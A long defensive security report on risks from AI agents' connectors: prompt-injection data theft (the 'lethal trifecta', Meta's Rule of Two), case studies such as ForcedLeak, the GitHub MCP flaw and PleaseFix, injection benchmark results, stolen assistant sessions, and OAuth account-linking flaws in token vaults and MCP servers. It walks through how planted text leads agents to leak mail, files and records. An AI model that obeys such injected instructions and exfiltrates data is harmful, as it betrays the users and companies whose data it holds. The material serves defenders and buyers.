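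In this example, the database received a query that the agent's token permits, and the mail service received an ordinary request to send. Nobody stole a token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions someone has authorised. The logs may not help much either, since most organisations do not give an agent its own identity. Only 21.9% did in a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite.

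The agent follows the outsider's text because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of the email as one sequence of text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. He notes that models are useful because they follow instructions in text, so developers can't simply switch that behavior off.

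*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes how an attacker can chain individually harmless tools to leak data. It also describes how an agent can work out a private fact from several sources that each reveal little. A reviewer who approves connectors one at a time is likely to miss both threats.

A person can interrupt the attack path at the last step. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* states that Claude can send, reply to and forward mail, and by default asks the user to approve each of these actions. On Anthropic's company plans, account owners decide whether members can turn off the approval prompt. That setting deserves as much of a reviewer's attention as the token's scopes, because the token permits sending whether or not the prompt is on.

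### Two tests for a set of connections

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for the risk of data theft. An agent fails if it has access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. An attacker can then trick the agent into fetching the data and sending it. Removing any one of the three blocks that kind of theft, even if the model still follows the attacker's text.

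The third ingredient, a way to send data out, is the easiest to overlook. Email is an obvious example, but a tool that only reads the web can also leak data, because the agent can put data into the address it requests when it loads an image or opens a page.

The test has to cover the whole set of connections, as this example for four of an assistant's tools shows.

| Connection | Text from outsiders | Private data | Way to send data out |
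|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, read and send | Yes, from anyone who knows the address | Yes | Yes |
| Calendar, read only | Yes, in invitations | Yes | No |
| Internal documents, read only | Only if outsiders can share or upload files | Yes | No |
| Web search and page fetching | Yes | No | Yes, in the addresses it requests |

The mailbox fails the test by itself. The internal documents and the web tool each pass separately, but an agent connected to both fails, because a hostile web page can instruct the agent to read a document and send its contents out in a second page request.

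Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It says that, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within one session: [A] it processes untrustworthy input, [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

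Meta gives one email assistant design for each permitted pair. The assistant can process mail only from trusted senders, which removes [A]. It can work without real private data, for instance in a test environment, which removes [B]. Or it can limit sending to trusted recipients or to drafts a person has checked, which restricts [C]. An agent may also change configuration during a session. It could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change has to be one-way because hostile text from the web may still be in the agent's context.

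Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changing things as well as sending data out. But in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy input and changing things "safe". An agent that reads public support requests and can close accounts could do a lot of damage without seeing any private data. Meta's team accepted the criticism and changed the diagram. The rule is best read as a minimum standard against the worst outcomes, and Meta says it should supplement limits on agents' permissions, not replace them.

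Much depends on how well people supervise the agent. Willison reports a study that Anthropic published in August 2026 with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. "Auto mode", in which software decides instead of the user, would have blocked 89% of those commands. People may be more careful with their own company's mailbox than testers are in a paid session, but the result is still a strong reason not to treat frequent approval prompts as reliable supervision. People are more likely to consider a request carefully if the system asks rarely, and only about messages leaving the company.

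### Four demonstrations from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 researchers found that GitHub's official MCP server combined all three parts of the trifecta in one tool. Willison explains that the server could read issues in public repositories, which anyone can file, read the user's private repositories, and publish what it had read by creating pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Developers have good reasons to want each of these permissions. GitHub could hardly block this attack path in its server without removing one of the features, but a user could block it with a token that covers only one repository.

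Accounts differ on whether anyone abused this flaw. Willison counts it among the exploits that researchers report, while Shen and colleagues describe it as an incident in which attackers planted malicious files. Their evidence is a published security advisory, which does not establish that anyone stole data.

ForcedLeak, disclosed in September 2025, affected Agentforce, Salesforce's product for running AI agents on customer records. An attacker could submit text through a public web form that creates sales leads. According to Willison, when an employee asked the agent about such a lead, the agent could collect the email addresses of other leads and put them into the address of an image. Displaying the image sent the data out. Salesforce restricted where images could come from, but its list of permitted sites included a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers, Sasi Levi and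 Noma Security, registered the domain and received lead data on their own server. Salesforce corrected the list and then stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, reported in May 2026, could let attackers use email to steal files from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. The agent could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. Such a message could contain an external image, and opening the message would contact an outside server. The agent could also obtain OneDrive download links that worked without a further login. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent leak a link to a private file, and anyone who received the link could download the file. Requiring approval for self-addressed mail or blocking external images in the mail display would have prevented this.

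The longest of the four chains comes from PleaseFix, a class of flaws that researchers found in five browsers with built-in agents and presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that after a single request to summarise an inbox, Claude in Chrome leaked the Gmail messages, shared the victim's Google Drive, and let the attacker take over the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The agent had no credentials of its own and worked in sessions the user had already opened. The user had not set up a connector for each of those services, so a list of OAuth grants would have shown only part of what the agent could reach.

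None of these accounts identifies a victim outside the research. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way. The lack of known thefts is somewhat reassuring, but this kind of leak leaves few traces that a victim would recognise.

Vendors have mostly responded by restricting how data can leave. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, available for ChatGPT since June 2026, limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. It does not stop hostile text from reaching the model, and OpenAI warns that such text can still affect an answer. It is also hard to block every route by which data can leave. Claude's page-fetching tool could open only addresses that came from the user, from its search tool or from pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul used links on fetched pages to lead Claude through a series of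 addresses that spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from opening links found on fetched pages.

A vendor can restrict how its own product sends data out. But when a user combines tools from several vendors, one tool may supply private data and another a way to send it out, and neither vendor sees the combination. This is why Willison advises users to avoid the "lethal trifecta" (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally) themselves instead of waiting for a fix.

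### Experiments with 2026 models

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested agents under fairly realistic conditions. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a real server with test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They wrote 169 attacks and delivered them through chats, email, local documents, code repositories and public web posts. The goals included leaking protected information, changing security settings and transferring money. An attack counted as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

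Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Three of the five models were American (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two were Chinese (GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5). Success rates differed greatly between channels. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against every model, although they were plain requests from an unverified member of the chat. The most resistant model failed in 18 cases overall, so only 3 of the other 154 attacks (about 2%) succeeded against it, compared with 35 (about 23%) against the least resistant model.

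The group-chat result may reflect the software around the model more than the model itself. Zhao and colleagues point out that this software can pass on a chat message in a form normally reserved for instructions, in which case the model has little basis for treating it as untrusted. If so, a defender could fix the problem by limiting who can address the agent in a shared channel, but not by choosing a better model.

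Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that filters incoming text and then checks each tool call before it runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted only 1% of 899 tool calls in harmless work. But they designed the defence for these particular attacks and warn that the result is not a general guarantee.

*COPEX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use MCP, covers 25 types of attack and nine models. The models rank differently depending on the type of attack. In indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text comes from outside content, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7, while every attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, and 93.3% did against Gemini 3.1. In "tool misuse via confused AI", attacks succeeded in 93.3% of runs against both Claude models but only 26.7% against Gemini 3.1. A buyer who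 picks a model for its good score on one kind of attack may therefore get a poor one on another. Each figure rests on only 15 runs, so a model that scored zero could still have a true attack success rate of nearly one in five.

Attackers succeed more often when they refine their text. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), an optimised attack succeeded in 69.8% of cases in an email environment, 59.3% in GitHub and 55.0% in Slack, averaged over the models and goals. The highest rate for any combination of platform and goal was 79.4%, for stealing data through email. Deleting data worked more often in GitHub (73.0%) than in Slack (54.0%), so no platform or goal is safe in every case.

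The most encouraging result comes from a test of coding agents that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The company tested models in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 running in auto mode. Willison welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. He thinks an attack might still work if it used a malicious software package that looks like a normal step in running a project's tests. The newer Claude models may well resist injected text far better than the models in the other experiments. But the test covered only coding tools, and the Claude models also had auto mode's safeguards. A company can't assume the same protection for an agent that it assembles from other parts and connects to mail, chat and customer records.

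Success rates range from zero to 100% depending on the model, channel and attack, so an average is of little use for planning. A defender mapping connections should assume that an outsider's text can steer the agent, and then work out what the agent could reach.

### One login to everything linked

An attacker who takes over the user's assistant account does not need to trick the agent. In late August 2026, Anthropic signed some Claude users out and told them that malware had copied their login sessions. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) lists Lumma, Vidar and RedLine among the programs involved. These programs copy the browser cookies that keep a user signed in, so a thief can skip the login, as with a stolen token. Anthropic said it had no reason to believe that the malware was related to Claude.

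The reported damage was stolen usage. Anthropic told users that the thefts probably explained usage limits that seemed to refill and then drain, according to a notice quoted in *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026). Anthropic removed saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. Neither article mentions any misuse of connectors. A market for AI access explains why thieves would want usage alone. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a service called Poison Claude that forwarded its customers' prompts to Anthropic and had nearly 900 active users.

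This campaign therefore did not demonstrate abuse of connectors, but such abuse is possible. Someone with a working session could ask Claude to search the linked mailbox without ever holding the Google token. The approval prompts described above would not protect the victim, because they would appear on the thief's screen. The thief could also read some data without using a connector, since Anthropic stores what its Google connectors retrieve along with the chat until the user deletes it. A few searches of old mail would also be harder for a victim to notice than drained usage.

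The account can also give an attacker access to other computers. In *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026), Weizman described a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to the Claude program on a computer. A browser extension that could control the Claude website could use Dispatch to run code on any machine signed into the same account. If an employee used a personal Claude account on a work laptop, such an extension in their browser at home could run code on the laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other features share its design.

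Okta, which sells login services, studied how often criminals obtain such sessions. It counted the login tokens for several providers in data from 5,871 infected machines. A seller had released the data for free on Telegram on 2 August 2026.

| Provider | Machines with a token | Share of machines | Tokens found | Not yet expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 71% | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) |
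| Microsoft | 1,753 | 30% | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) |
| Anthropic | 404 | 7% | 561 | 164 (29%) |
| Notion | 86 | 1% | 90 | 79 (88%) |

Okta's finding that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens depends on counting every Google login as AI-related. Google uses the same login for Gemini, its AI assistant, as for mail, documents and everything else. Anthropic's tokens were on one machine in fourteen. Okta also found 24 API keys for AI services that still worked, and 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI.

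The free sample may differ from the data that criminals pay for. An unexpired token may also fail, because the provider may have revoked it or accept it only from certain network addresses. Still, the Google figures are a useful comparison for judging the danger of a stolen assistant session. The assistant adds little access to Google mail if the thief also finds a working Google session on the same machine. It adds more access when it links to platforms whose sessions are not in the same browser, such as a customer database or code host that the employee rarely opens. Okta does not report how many of the 404 machines with an Anthropic token also had a Google one.

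### What an administrator can revoke

Google Workspace administrators can revoke the access that employees give AI assistants to company Google accounts, although some press coverage has claimed otherwise. They can see which outside applications have used the organisation's data, how many users each has and which services it requested. Details of a newly authorised application typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear. Administrators can block an application, or restrict a service such as Gmail to applications they trust. Restricting a service revokes the tokens of every application not marked as trusted.

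Revoking a token without blocking the application may achieve little, because the employee can grant the permission again, according to 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace*. In late November 2026, Google announced new controls on how AI assistants access Gmail and its other business applications. Customers and developers complained that the change could make it harder to build agents, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*.

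The claim is more accurate for other kinds of access. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes personal agents that sign in with an employee's saved password, use an API key the employee created, or run on a laptop and read whatever is there. An agent that signs in with a password looks like the employee to the platform, so the controls on outside applications do not cover it, and an administrator has to find it by other means.

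### Whether agents add risk or only reveal it

A sceptic can object that the agent is the wrong thing to worry about. Anthropic says that Claude "mirrors your existing permissions", so an assistant that can open every contract in Google Drive belongs to an employee who could already open them. On this view, the company gave the employee too much access long ago, and the agent only reveals this. Okta's figures support this objection, since thieves found far more Google sessions than assistant sessions. So do the thefts through Drift and Klue, in which attackers used ordinary tokens and did not need an agent to misbehave.

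This objection is right about the remedy in many cases. If the employee can open 50 contracts instead of 5,000, then an injected instruction, a stolen session and a stolen token all expose less. It is less convincing where each permission was appropriate. The developer in the GitHub demonstration needed to read both public issues and private code, and a reviewer would have had no reason to call either permission too broad. Before the agent came along, an outsider's comment on a public issue could not cause private code to appear in a pull request unless the developer was persuaded to put it there. (An agent that uses an integration account can even exceed its user's permissions, as in the confused-deputy problem.)

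Maloyan and Namiot provide some evidence on this point, again from 2024 models. They varied only how freely data could flow between an agent's MCP servers. With no restriction, 61.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 94.2% of its legitimate tasks. When users had to approve each flow between servers, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 87.4% of its tasks. A complete ban on such flows cut successful attacks to 8.7%. Much of the danger therefore came from the combination of servers, not from the breadth of any single permission. The ban also reduced completed tasks to 61.8%, because many of the tasks people want an agent to do involve using data from one platform in another.

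## Weaknesses in the services that link accounts and store tokens

Many developers of AI agents rely on an intermediary, rather than the agent itself, to take users through the consent process and to store and renew the resulting tokens. An intermediary that does this for many applications is called a token vault, and Amazon and Microsoft each run one. Automation services such as Zapier do the same for their own users, as do many remote MCP servers.

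A break-in at such a service can expose every token it stores, but an attacker may not need to break in. If the service does not correctly track who is linking which account, it may attach a victim's token to the attacker's login and then serve the attacker like any other user. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 found many services vulnerable to this mistake or similar ones.

### How a token vault links an account

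Suppose the vendor of the manufacturer's assistant uses a vault, and an employee clicks "connect Dropbox". *Back to the Future* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes what usually happens next. The vendor's server sends the vault the employee's user ID, the connector's name and the vendor's own API key. The vault creates an empty record, called a connection, and returns its ID with a link to Dropbox's consent page. OAuth then proceeds as usual, except that the authorization code goes to the vault's callback address, and the vault stores the resulting tokens under the connection.

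The vendor keeps only the connection ID, which is not a secret. When the assistant needs a file, the vendor's server sends the ID and the vendor's API key to the vault. Some vaults then return an access token, while others call Dropbox themselves and return the result.

OAuth was designed for a single client that both identifies its user and holds the tokens, but a vault divides these roles between two parties. The vendor knows which employee is logged in, while the vault alone handles the exchange with Dropbox. The vault has no access to the employee's login session, because that session belongs to the vendor's website. The OAuth standards do not cover how the vendor and the vault should coordinate, so each vault has its own method.

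### The user, the connector and the customer organisation

The vault must tie each token to one user, one connector and one customer organisation, which is the company that builds on the vault (here, the assistant's vendor). *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can break each of these bindings.

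If the vault does not check who completes the linking, an attacker with an account at the same assistant can start linking Dropbox and send the consent link to an employee. When the employee clicks it, Dropbox receives an ordinary request from a known application and may skip the consent screen if the employee has approved that application before. The vault then stores the employee's token under the connection that the attacker opened. The attacker never sees the token but can ask the assistant for the employee's files. Luo and colleagues call this cross-user session fixation.

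A service that mixes up connectors can send an authorization code to the wrong server. Suppose an attacker publishes a connector and an employee links it. The attacker's server forwards the browser to Dropbox, which issues a code for the employee's account and returns it to the service. The service still has the attacker's connector on record, so it sends the code to the attacker's server. The attacker can then use the code to link the employee's Dropbox to the attacker's account on the service. Some services are also open to the reverse attack, which links the attacker's Dropbox to the employee's account on the service, so anything the assistant saves to Dropbox goes to the attacker.

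When a vault has many customers, an attacker can sign up as one and add a custom connector. If all customers share one callback address, that connector can collect codes meant for another customer's connector. The manufacturer's vendor could still be exposed even if it refused all outside connectors.

Customers may also share a single registration at Dropbox. Dropbox then cannot tell the vault's customers apart, so an employee who approves one application has in effect approved all of them. A hostile application behind the same vault can then access the employee's files without a consent screen (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, IETF draft, 2026).

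### Why PKCE does not help

A vendor asked about these attacks may point to PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), a check that ties a token request to its authorization request. For each linking attempt, the client generates a random value and sends a hash of it (a scrambled form that can't be reversed) with the authorization request. The client must reveal the original value when it exchanges the code, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot redeem it.

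PKCE does not check who started the attempt. In session fixation, the attacker starts the attempt and the employee finishes it. Because it is a single attempt, the vault's two values match, and the token ends up in the attacker's account.

In the connector attack, the employee's browser passes through the attacker's server on its way to Dropbox. The attacker can replace the hash with one from their own attempt, so Dropbox ties the employee's code to the attacker's value. The check then succeeds when the attacker uses the stolen code.

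OAuth's other common safeguard, the state value, has similar limits. The client sends this random string with the request and expects it back with the code. In session fixation, the string correctly identifies a session, but that session belongs to the attacker. In the connector attack, the attacker's server passes the employee's valid string on to Dropbox, which returns it unchanged.

### Integration platforms: 16 of 18 were vulnerable

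In *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (2025), Luo, Wang and colleagues tested integration platforms, which link a user's accounts at other services and act in them. They began with 24 well-known platforms and removed six that did not let outside developers publish connectors. Of the remaining 18, six automate workflows, eight are virtual assistants and four control smart homes.

The researchers wrote a tool that starts account linking for two existing connectors, swaps their identifiers in the callback and records whether the platform rejects the swap. They confirmed the results by hand, using their own accounts and unpublished test connectors.

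Sixteen of the 18 platforms were vulnerable, including Microsoft Power Automate, Workato, Amazon Alexa and Google Home. Eleven let an attacker take over accounts that a victim could link, and the other five allowed the reverse attack. On nine platforms the victim only had to click a link, and the attacker did not have to publish a connector. The other two platforms, Zapier and IFTTT, were not vulnerable because they already compared the connector that started the process with the one named in the callback address.

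Power Automate had the most serious flaw, with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. With one click, a victim could give an attacker access to more than 50 Microsoft applications, including Outlook mail and Azure Key Vault, where companies keep passwords and keys. Microsoft's own applications needed no consent, so the victim only had to be signed in to a Microsoft account. The attack worked even on people who had never used Power Automate, so a company's list of its Power Automate connections would not have revealed the danger.

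By November 2024, more than 120 days after the reports, 11 of the 16 vendors had replied and nine had fixed their platforms. Six of the nine added the comparison that Zapier and IFTTT used, which removes the cause. The other three added a consent screen, which protects only users who recognise a hostile connector and refuse it.

The full fix can take a long time on a platform that uses one callback address for all connectors, because each connector's developer must register a new address. If the platform drops the shared address immediately, it will break every connector that still relies on it. Microsoft gave connectors separate addresses and showed an extra consent screen during the change.

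A first fix may also be incomplete. One leading AI assistant, which Luo and colleagues do not name, had no state value. Its engineers added one, but the assistant remained vulnerable to the reverse attack until the researchers contacted them again.

The figure of 16 out of 18 applies to popular platforms with open marketplaces, and two-thirds of the sample were virtual assistants or smart-home systems. Four of the six workflow platforms were vulnerable. The tests are at least two years old, so a buyer should ask about a platform's current state rather than rely on its result in this study.

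The researchers also examined four open-source projects (n8n, Activepieces, Automatisch and Nango), and none had the defence. Another product, Trigger.dev, had the same flaw because it used Nango to link accounts. A company that hosts such software itself avoids keeping its tokens in a store shared with strangers, but its copy may still have the same bugs as everyone else's.

### Connectors and token vaults: 40 vendors and the AgentCore fix

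A 2026 study by Luo and colleagues covered a wider range of products: applications with connectors, integration platforms and the services on which developers build AI agents. They found 40 vendors vulnerable to cross-user session fixation. Eight of these ran token vaults that were also vulnerable to attacks between customers. The count does not show what share of the market has the flaw.

In a smaller test, the researchers used a scanner they had built for Android apps, where the problem arises easily because users log in inside the app but give consent in a separate browser. Of 27 apps that they had confirmed could link accounts, 23 were vulnerable. The scanner found 20 of the 23 and raised no false alarms. It checks whether the app handles the callback, so its results are weak evidence about agents that run only on the web.

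Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents, had both kinds of flaw. One user of an agent could gain access to another user's Dropbox by sending a link. A hostile customer could also collect Dropbox codes meant for another customer's connector, because the vault used one callback address for everyone.

Amazon fixed the second flaw by giving each connector a callback address unique across all customers and requiring the address to match throughout the process. The first was harder to fix because the vault has no information about who is logged in to the customer's application. After consent, AgentCore now sends the browser back to that application, which confirms the user's identity before the vault obtains the token.

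This fix leaves part of the work to the customer. According to AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding*, a customer's web application must host its own callback address, register it with AgentCore and verify the user's browser session. Amazon's starter toolkit does most of this automatically on a developer's own machine, so a successful test there does not prove that the deployed application verifies the session.

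Some programs, such as coding tools, cannot perform these steps. For these programs, Amazon now offers a hosted page that handles consent (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now offers a managed consent portal*, 2026). Users can also check the status of their connections there without asking an administrator.

Sending the browser back can create a new flaw if an attacker can influence where it goes. Luo and colleagues found two cases at Microsoft, one of them critical, in which the browser could carry the authorization code to an address the attacker controlled. They recommend that a vault accept only an exact, registered address, with no wildcards.

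The method also fails for agents inside chat apps such as Slack and Telegram, because a browser can reopen the app but cannot easily return the user to the conversation with the agent. Microsoft's Copilot Studio instead shows the user a code in the browser to paste into the chat. This is weaker, since an attacker might persuade a victim to hand over the code.

### The IETF draft

Würtele and colleagues want to add these checks to the IETF's OAuth security guidance. A client would have to ensure that the user who starts linking an account also finishes it. It would also need a separate callback address for each combination of connector and customer. Because separate addresses are not enough on their own, the client would have to compare the address with its record of the attempt and stop if they did not match.

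The draft lets the vault share a registration among customers if it shows its own consent screen naming the application, though a user may then see two screens in a row. Otherwise, the vault must use a separate registration for each customer at every platform, which is a lot of work. The December 2025 version was stricter and prohibited sharing a completed registration between different owners.

The draft also covers a risk for services that prove their identity with a cryptographic key instead of a client secret. Such a service signs a statement addressed to the authorization server. If it uses the same key with every server, a hostile server can get it to sign a statement that an honest server will accept, and can then impersonate the service. Sender-bound tokens do not prevent this, because the impostor can obtain new tokens bound to its own key. The service can protect itself by addressing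 each statement to the server's verified identifier, or by using a different key for each server.

The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the draft, but its text could still change. Two of its four authors, Luo and Fung, also worked on the studies above, so the draft is not independent confirmation of those findings. Buyers can still ask a vendor which of the draft's requirements its product already meets.

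### Remote MCP servers: at least one flaw in all 119

Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of 7,973 remote MCP servers had no authentication. These included a company's internal customer database, not only tests or demonstrations. Anyone who could connect to the database could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

The researchers then looked for flaws in servers that did use OAuth. They could test only 119 of the 2,428 they had found, as this breakdown shows.

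| Step | Servers |
|---|---|
| Used OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertised automatic registration of new clients | 1,118 |
| Removed as duplicates | 387 |
| Removed because they required no authentication after all | 32 |
| Removed because of strict company access controls | 316 |
| Removed because of connection failures or other faults | 264 |
| Left to test | 119 |

All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and the researchers confirmed 325 flaws in total. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, let anyone register a new client with any callback address. An attacker could register their own address and send a victim a link to the server's real consent page. If the victim agreed, the server would send the authorization code to the attacker.

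The sample selection explains much of this result. The sample included only servers that offer automatic registration, and the most common flaw can exist only on such servers. The 316 servers behind company access controls may also be better protected. The finding that every server had a flaw therefore applies to servers open to outside clients and may not hold for all 2,428.

Other flaws do not depend on automatic registration. On 81 servers, a client could skip PKCE or use a weak form of it. PKCE makes an intercepted authorization code harder to use, although it does not prevent the linking attacks. On 72 servers, the consent page did not show where the code would go.

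The flaws also differ in severity. For example, a consent page that hides the destination helps an attacker only if the victim has already followed a malicious link. The researchers did not take over any real accounts. They stopped once they confirmed a flaw, and tried full attacks only in controlled settings.

Eighty-one servers (68%) had delegated access to another service, though these are not necessarily the same 81 that had weak PKCE. Such servers must also protect their link to the other service, and 18 of them had a flaw there. Twelve required PKCE from the agent but did not use it with the other service. Seven put the final destination of the code in the state value without protecting it, so an attacker could change the destination. One of these managed database projects, and an attacker could have used the flaw to take over a user's account. A server can avoid this flaw by keeping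 the destination in its own records and sending only a random reference to it.

### One token store or many

One break-in or flaw in a central token store can affect every customer. If 200 applications each have 500 users with three linked accounts, their shared vault holds tokens for 300,000 connections. An intruder in a single application that kept its own tokens would find 1,500, so the vault is worth far more effort to an attacker. Encrypting the stored tokens would not protect them from hostile code added to the service, as happened at Klue.

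The argument for a vault is that most developers are not OAuth specialists. Luo and colleagues describe token handling as complex and error-prone, and note that a vault relieves many small developers of it. AWS's *Overview of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* presents central management as a way to secure agents' credentials. A good security team can also fix a flaw once in the vault, whereas 200 developers would each have to hear about it and act.

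An example with invented numbers illustrates when this argument works. Suppose each of the 200 applications has a 2% chance per year of losing all its tokens, and a vault has a 0.5% chance. On average, thieves would steal 2% of all tokens per year from separate stores and 0.5% from the vault. The vault is four times safer by this measure, and also for a company that uses just one of the applications. But in one year out of 200, every customer would lose all its tokens at once. The 0.5% may also be optimistic, since a store with more tokens attracts more attackers.

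The calculation changes if the application can retrieve tokens from the vault, because an intruder in the application could then use its API key to collect them. A break-in at either place could therefore expose the tokens. If the two risks are independent, the yearly chance of loss is 1 − (0.98 × 0.995), or about 2.5%, which is higher than with no vault. In AWS's example for Google Drive, an agent retrieves the token and uses it directly. A vault that makes the calls itself keeps the token out of the application. An intruder in the application can still misuse the connection through the vault but can't steal the token, and the vault can limit or stop the calls.

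None of the three studies compared vaults with applications that store their own tokens, so they do not settle which is safer in practice. For a small developer without OAuth expertise, a vault that makes the calls itself and performs the checks above is probably the better choice. The case for a vault is weaker at a company with a capable security team and only a few connectors.

### Questions for a buyer

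If a company uses a vault through the vendor of its AI assistant rather than buying one directly, it should ask the vendor these questions. The vendor may have to pass some of them on to the vault's provider.

| Question | What a sound answer contains |
|---|---|
| How do you check that the person who finishes linking an account is the one who started it? | A check of the logged-in user before the service exchanges the code, a list of what the customer must build, and a separate method for chat apps. "We use PKCE" does not answer the question. |
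| How do you keep connectors and customers apart? | A callback address for each connector that is unique across all customers, and a comparison with the record of the attempt that stops the process if they differ. |
| Do your customers share a registration at the platforms you connect to? | A separate registration for each customer, or a consent screen that names the application and does not reuse consent given to another. |
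| Can our application, or its vendor, retrieve a token? | Preferably no, because the service makes the calls. Otherwise, only short-lived access tokens, with refresh tokens staying in the vault. |
| Who can read the token store or change the code that uses it? | A short list of roles, a second person's approval for code changes, and logs that the vendor can show. |
| If you run a remote MCP server, who can register a client with it? | Limits on permitted callback addresses, mandatory PKCE, and a consent page that shows where the code will go. |
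| Have researchers reported linking flaws in your product, and what did you change? | Dates, the cause, and whether every connector has moved to the full fix or some still rely on an extra consent screen. |
| If someone stole your tokens tonight, what would you do for us? | A list of our affected connections, the steps to revoke each one at the platform that issued it, and the time this took in the last drill. |

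A buyer can ask to see the first check demonstrated with two test users. One user starts linking an account, and the other tries to finish linking it. The service should refuse before it exchanges the code, and neither user should end up with a new connection.

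## Listing every grant, token and integration account

An inventory of integrations should start with the platforms that hold the most valuable data, because each platform records which applications have access to it. For most companies, these are the platforms used for email and documents, the customer database, source code and cloud accounts. A list of suppliers is a poor starting point because it would not have included the employee's "Allow All" grant at Vercel.

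The reviewer first exports each platform's records of connected applications, then adds integration accounts and static keys, and finally adds the connectors in AI assistants and any MCP servers. It helps to decide beforehand what counts as one entry. If many employees have given one application the same access, one entry per platform listing those users is enough. Each integration account and key needs its own entry because their permissions differ and someone has to revoke them one by one.

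### What Google, Microsoft and Salesforce export

None of the three platforms puts everything a reviewer needs in one export.

| | Google Workspace | Microsoft Entra | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A number; names need a separate request for each employee | One named user, or "all users" | The user of each token |
| Scopes | Yes | Yes | Not in the token list |
| Date of grant | In a log, for six months | Not in the grant record | Date of first use, on a separate page |
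| Last use | In the same log, in some editions | In a separate report, for each application as a whole | Yes, with the number of uses |
| Expiry | No | Only for the application's own secrets and certificates | No |

A company's Google administrators can download a list of "accessed apps", the outside applications that have used its Google data. To find out who authorised them, they need a script that checks employees one at a time through the interface described in Google's *REST Resource*. The interface returns the applications each person has authorised and their scopes, but no dates.

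The dates are in a log of grants and revocations. According to Google's *OAuth log events*, the log also includes individual API calls in some editions, such as Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus. A search covers the last seven days unless the reviewer changes the range, and an export is limited to 100,000 rows, or 30 million with Google's security investigation tool.

Microsoft Entra, the login and permission system behind Microsoft 365, lists two kinds of permissions separately. Delegated permissions let an application act for a signed-in user, while application permissions let it act on its own. Microsoft's *Review permissions granted to enterprise applications* gives a query for each. A reviewer who runs only the query for delegated permissions will miss application permissions, which are more dangerous. In the delegated list, records marked "AllPrincipals" are the ones to read first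 because they let an application act for every user in the company.

The grant record has no dates, but Microsoft offers a query that returns only the grants added, changed or deleted since the last run. A company that runs it every week can date new grants to within a week. The reports on last use require a paid Entra licence (P1 or P2). Microsoft warns that applications can also get access through other systems, including Entra's administrator roles, Exchange's own roles, and consent given for a single resource in Teams. A reviewer has to check each system separately.

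Salesforce is the most helpful of the three on last use and the least helpful on scope. The reviewer has to look up an application's scopes elsewhere, along with the permissions of the account it uses. Salesforce's *OauthToken* describes three traps in the export:

- Only a user with the "Customize Application" permission sees everyone's tokens. An export from any other account contains just that person's own.
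- A query returns at most 2,500 records. Reading in batches raises this to 4,000, because Salesforce rejects a starting point beyond record 2,000. Running a separate query for each user avoids the limit in most companies, and a count gives the total to check against.
- The field named "AccessToken" contains a refresh token, according to the documentation. The reviewer should leave it out, or the inventory itself becomes worth stealing.

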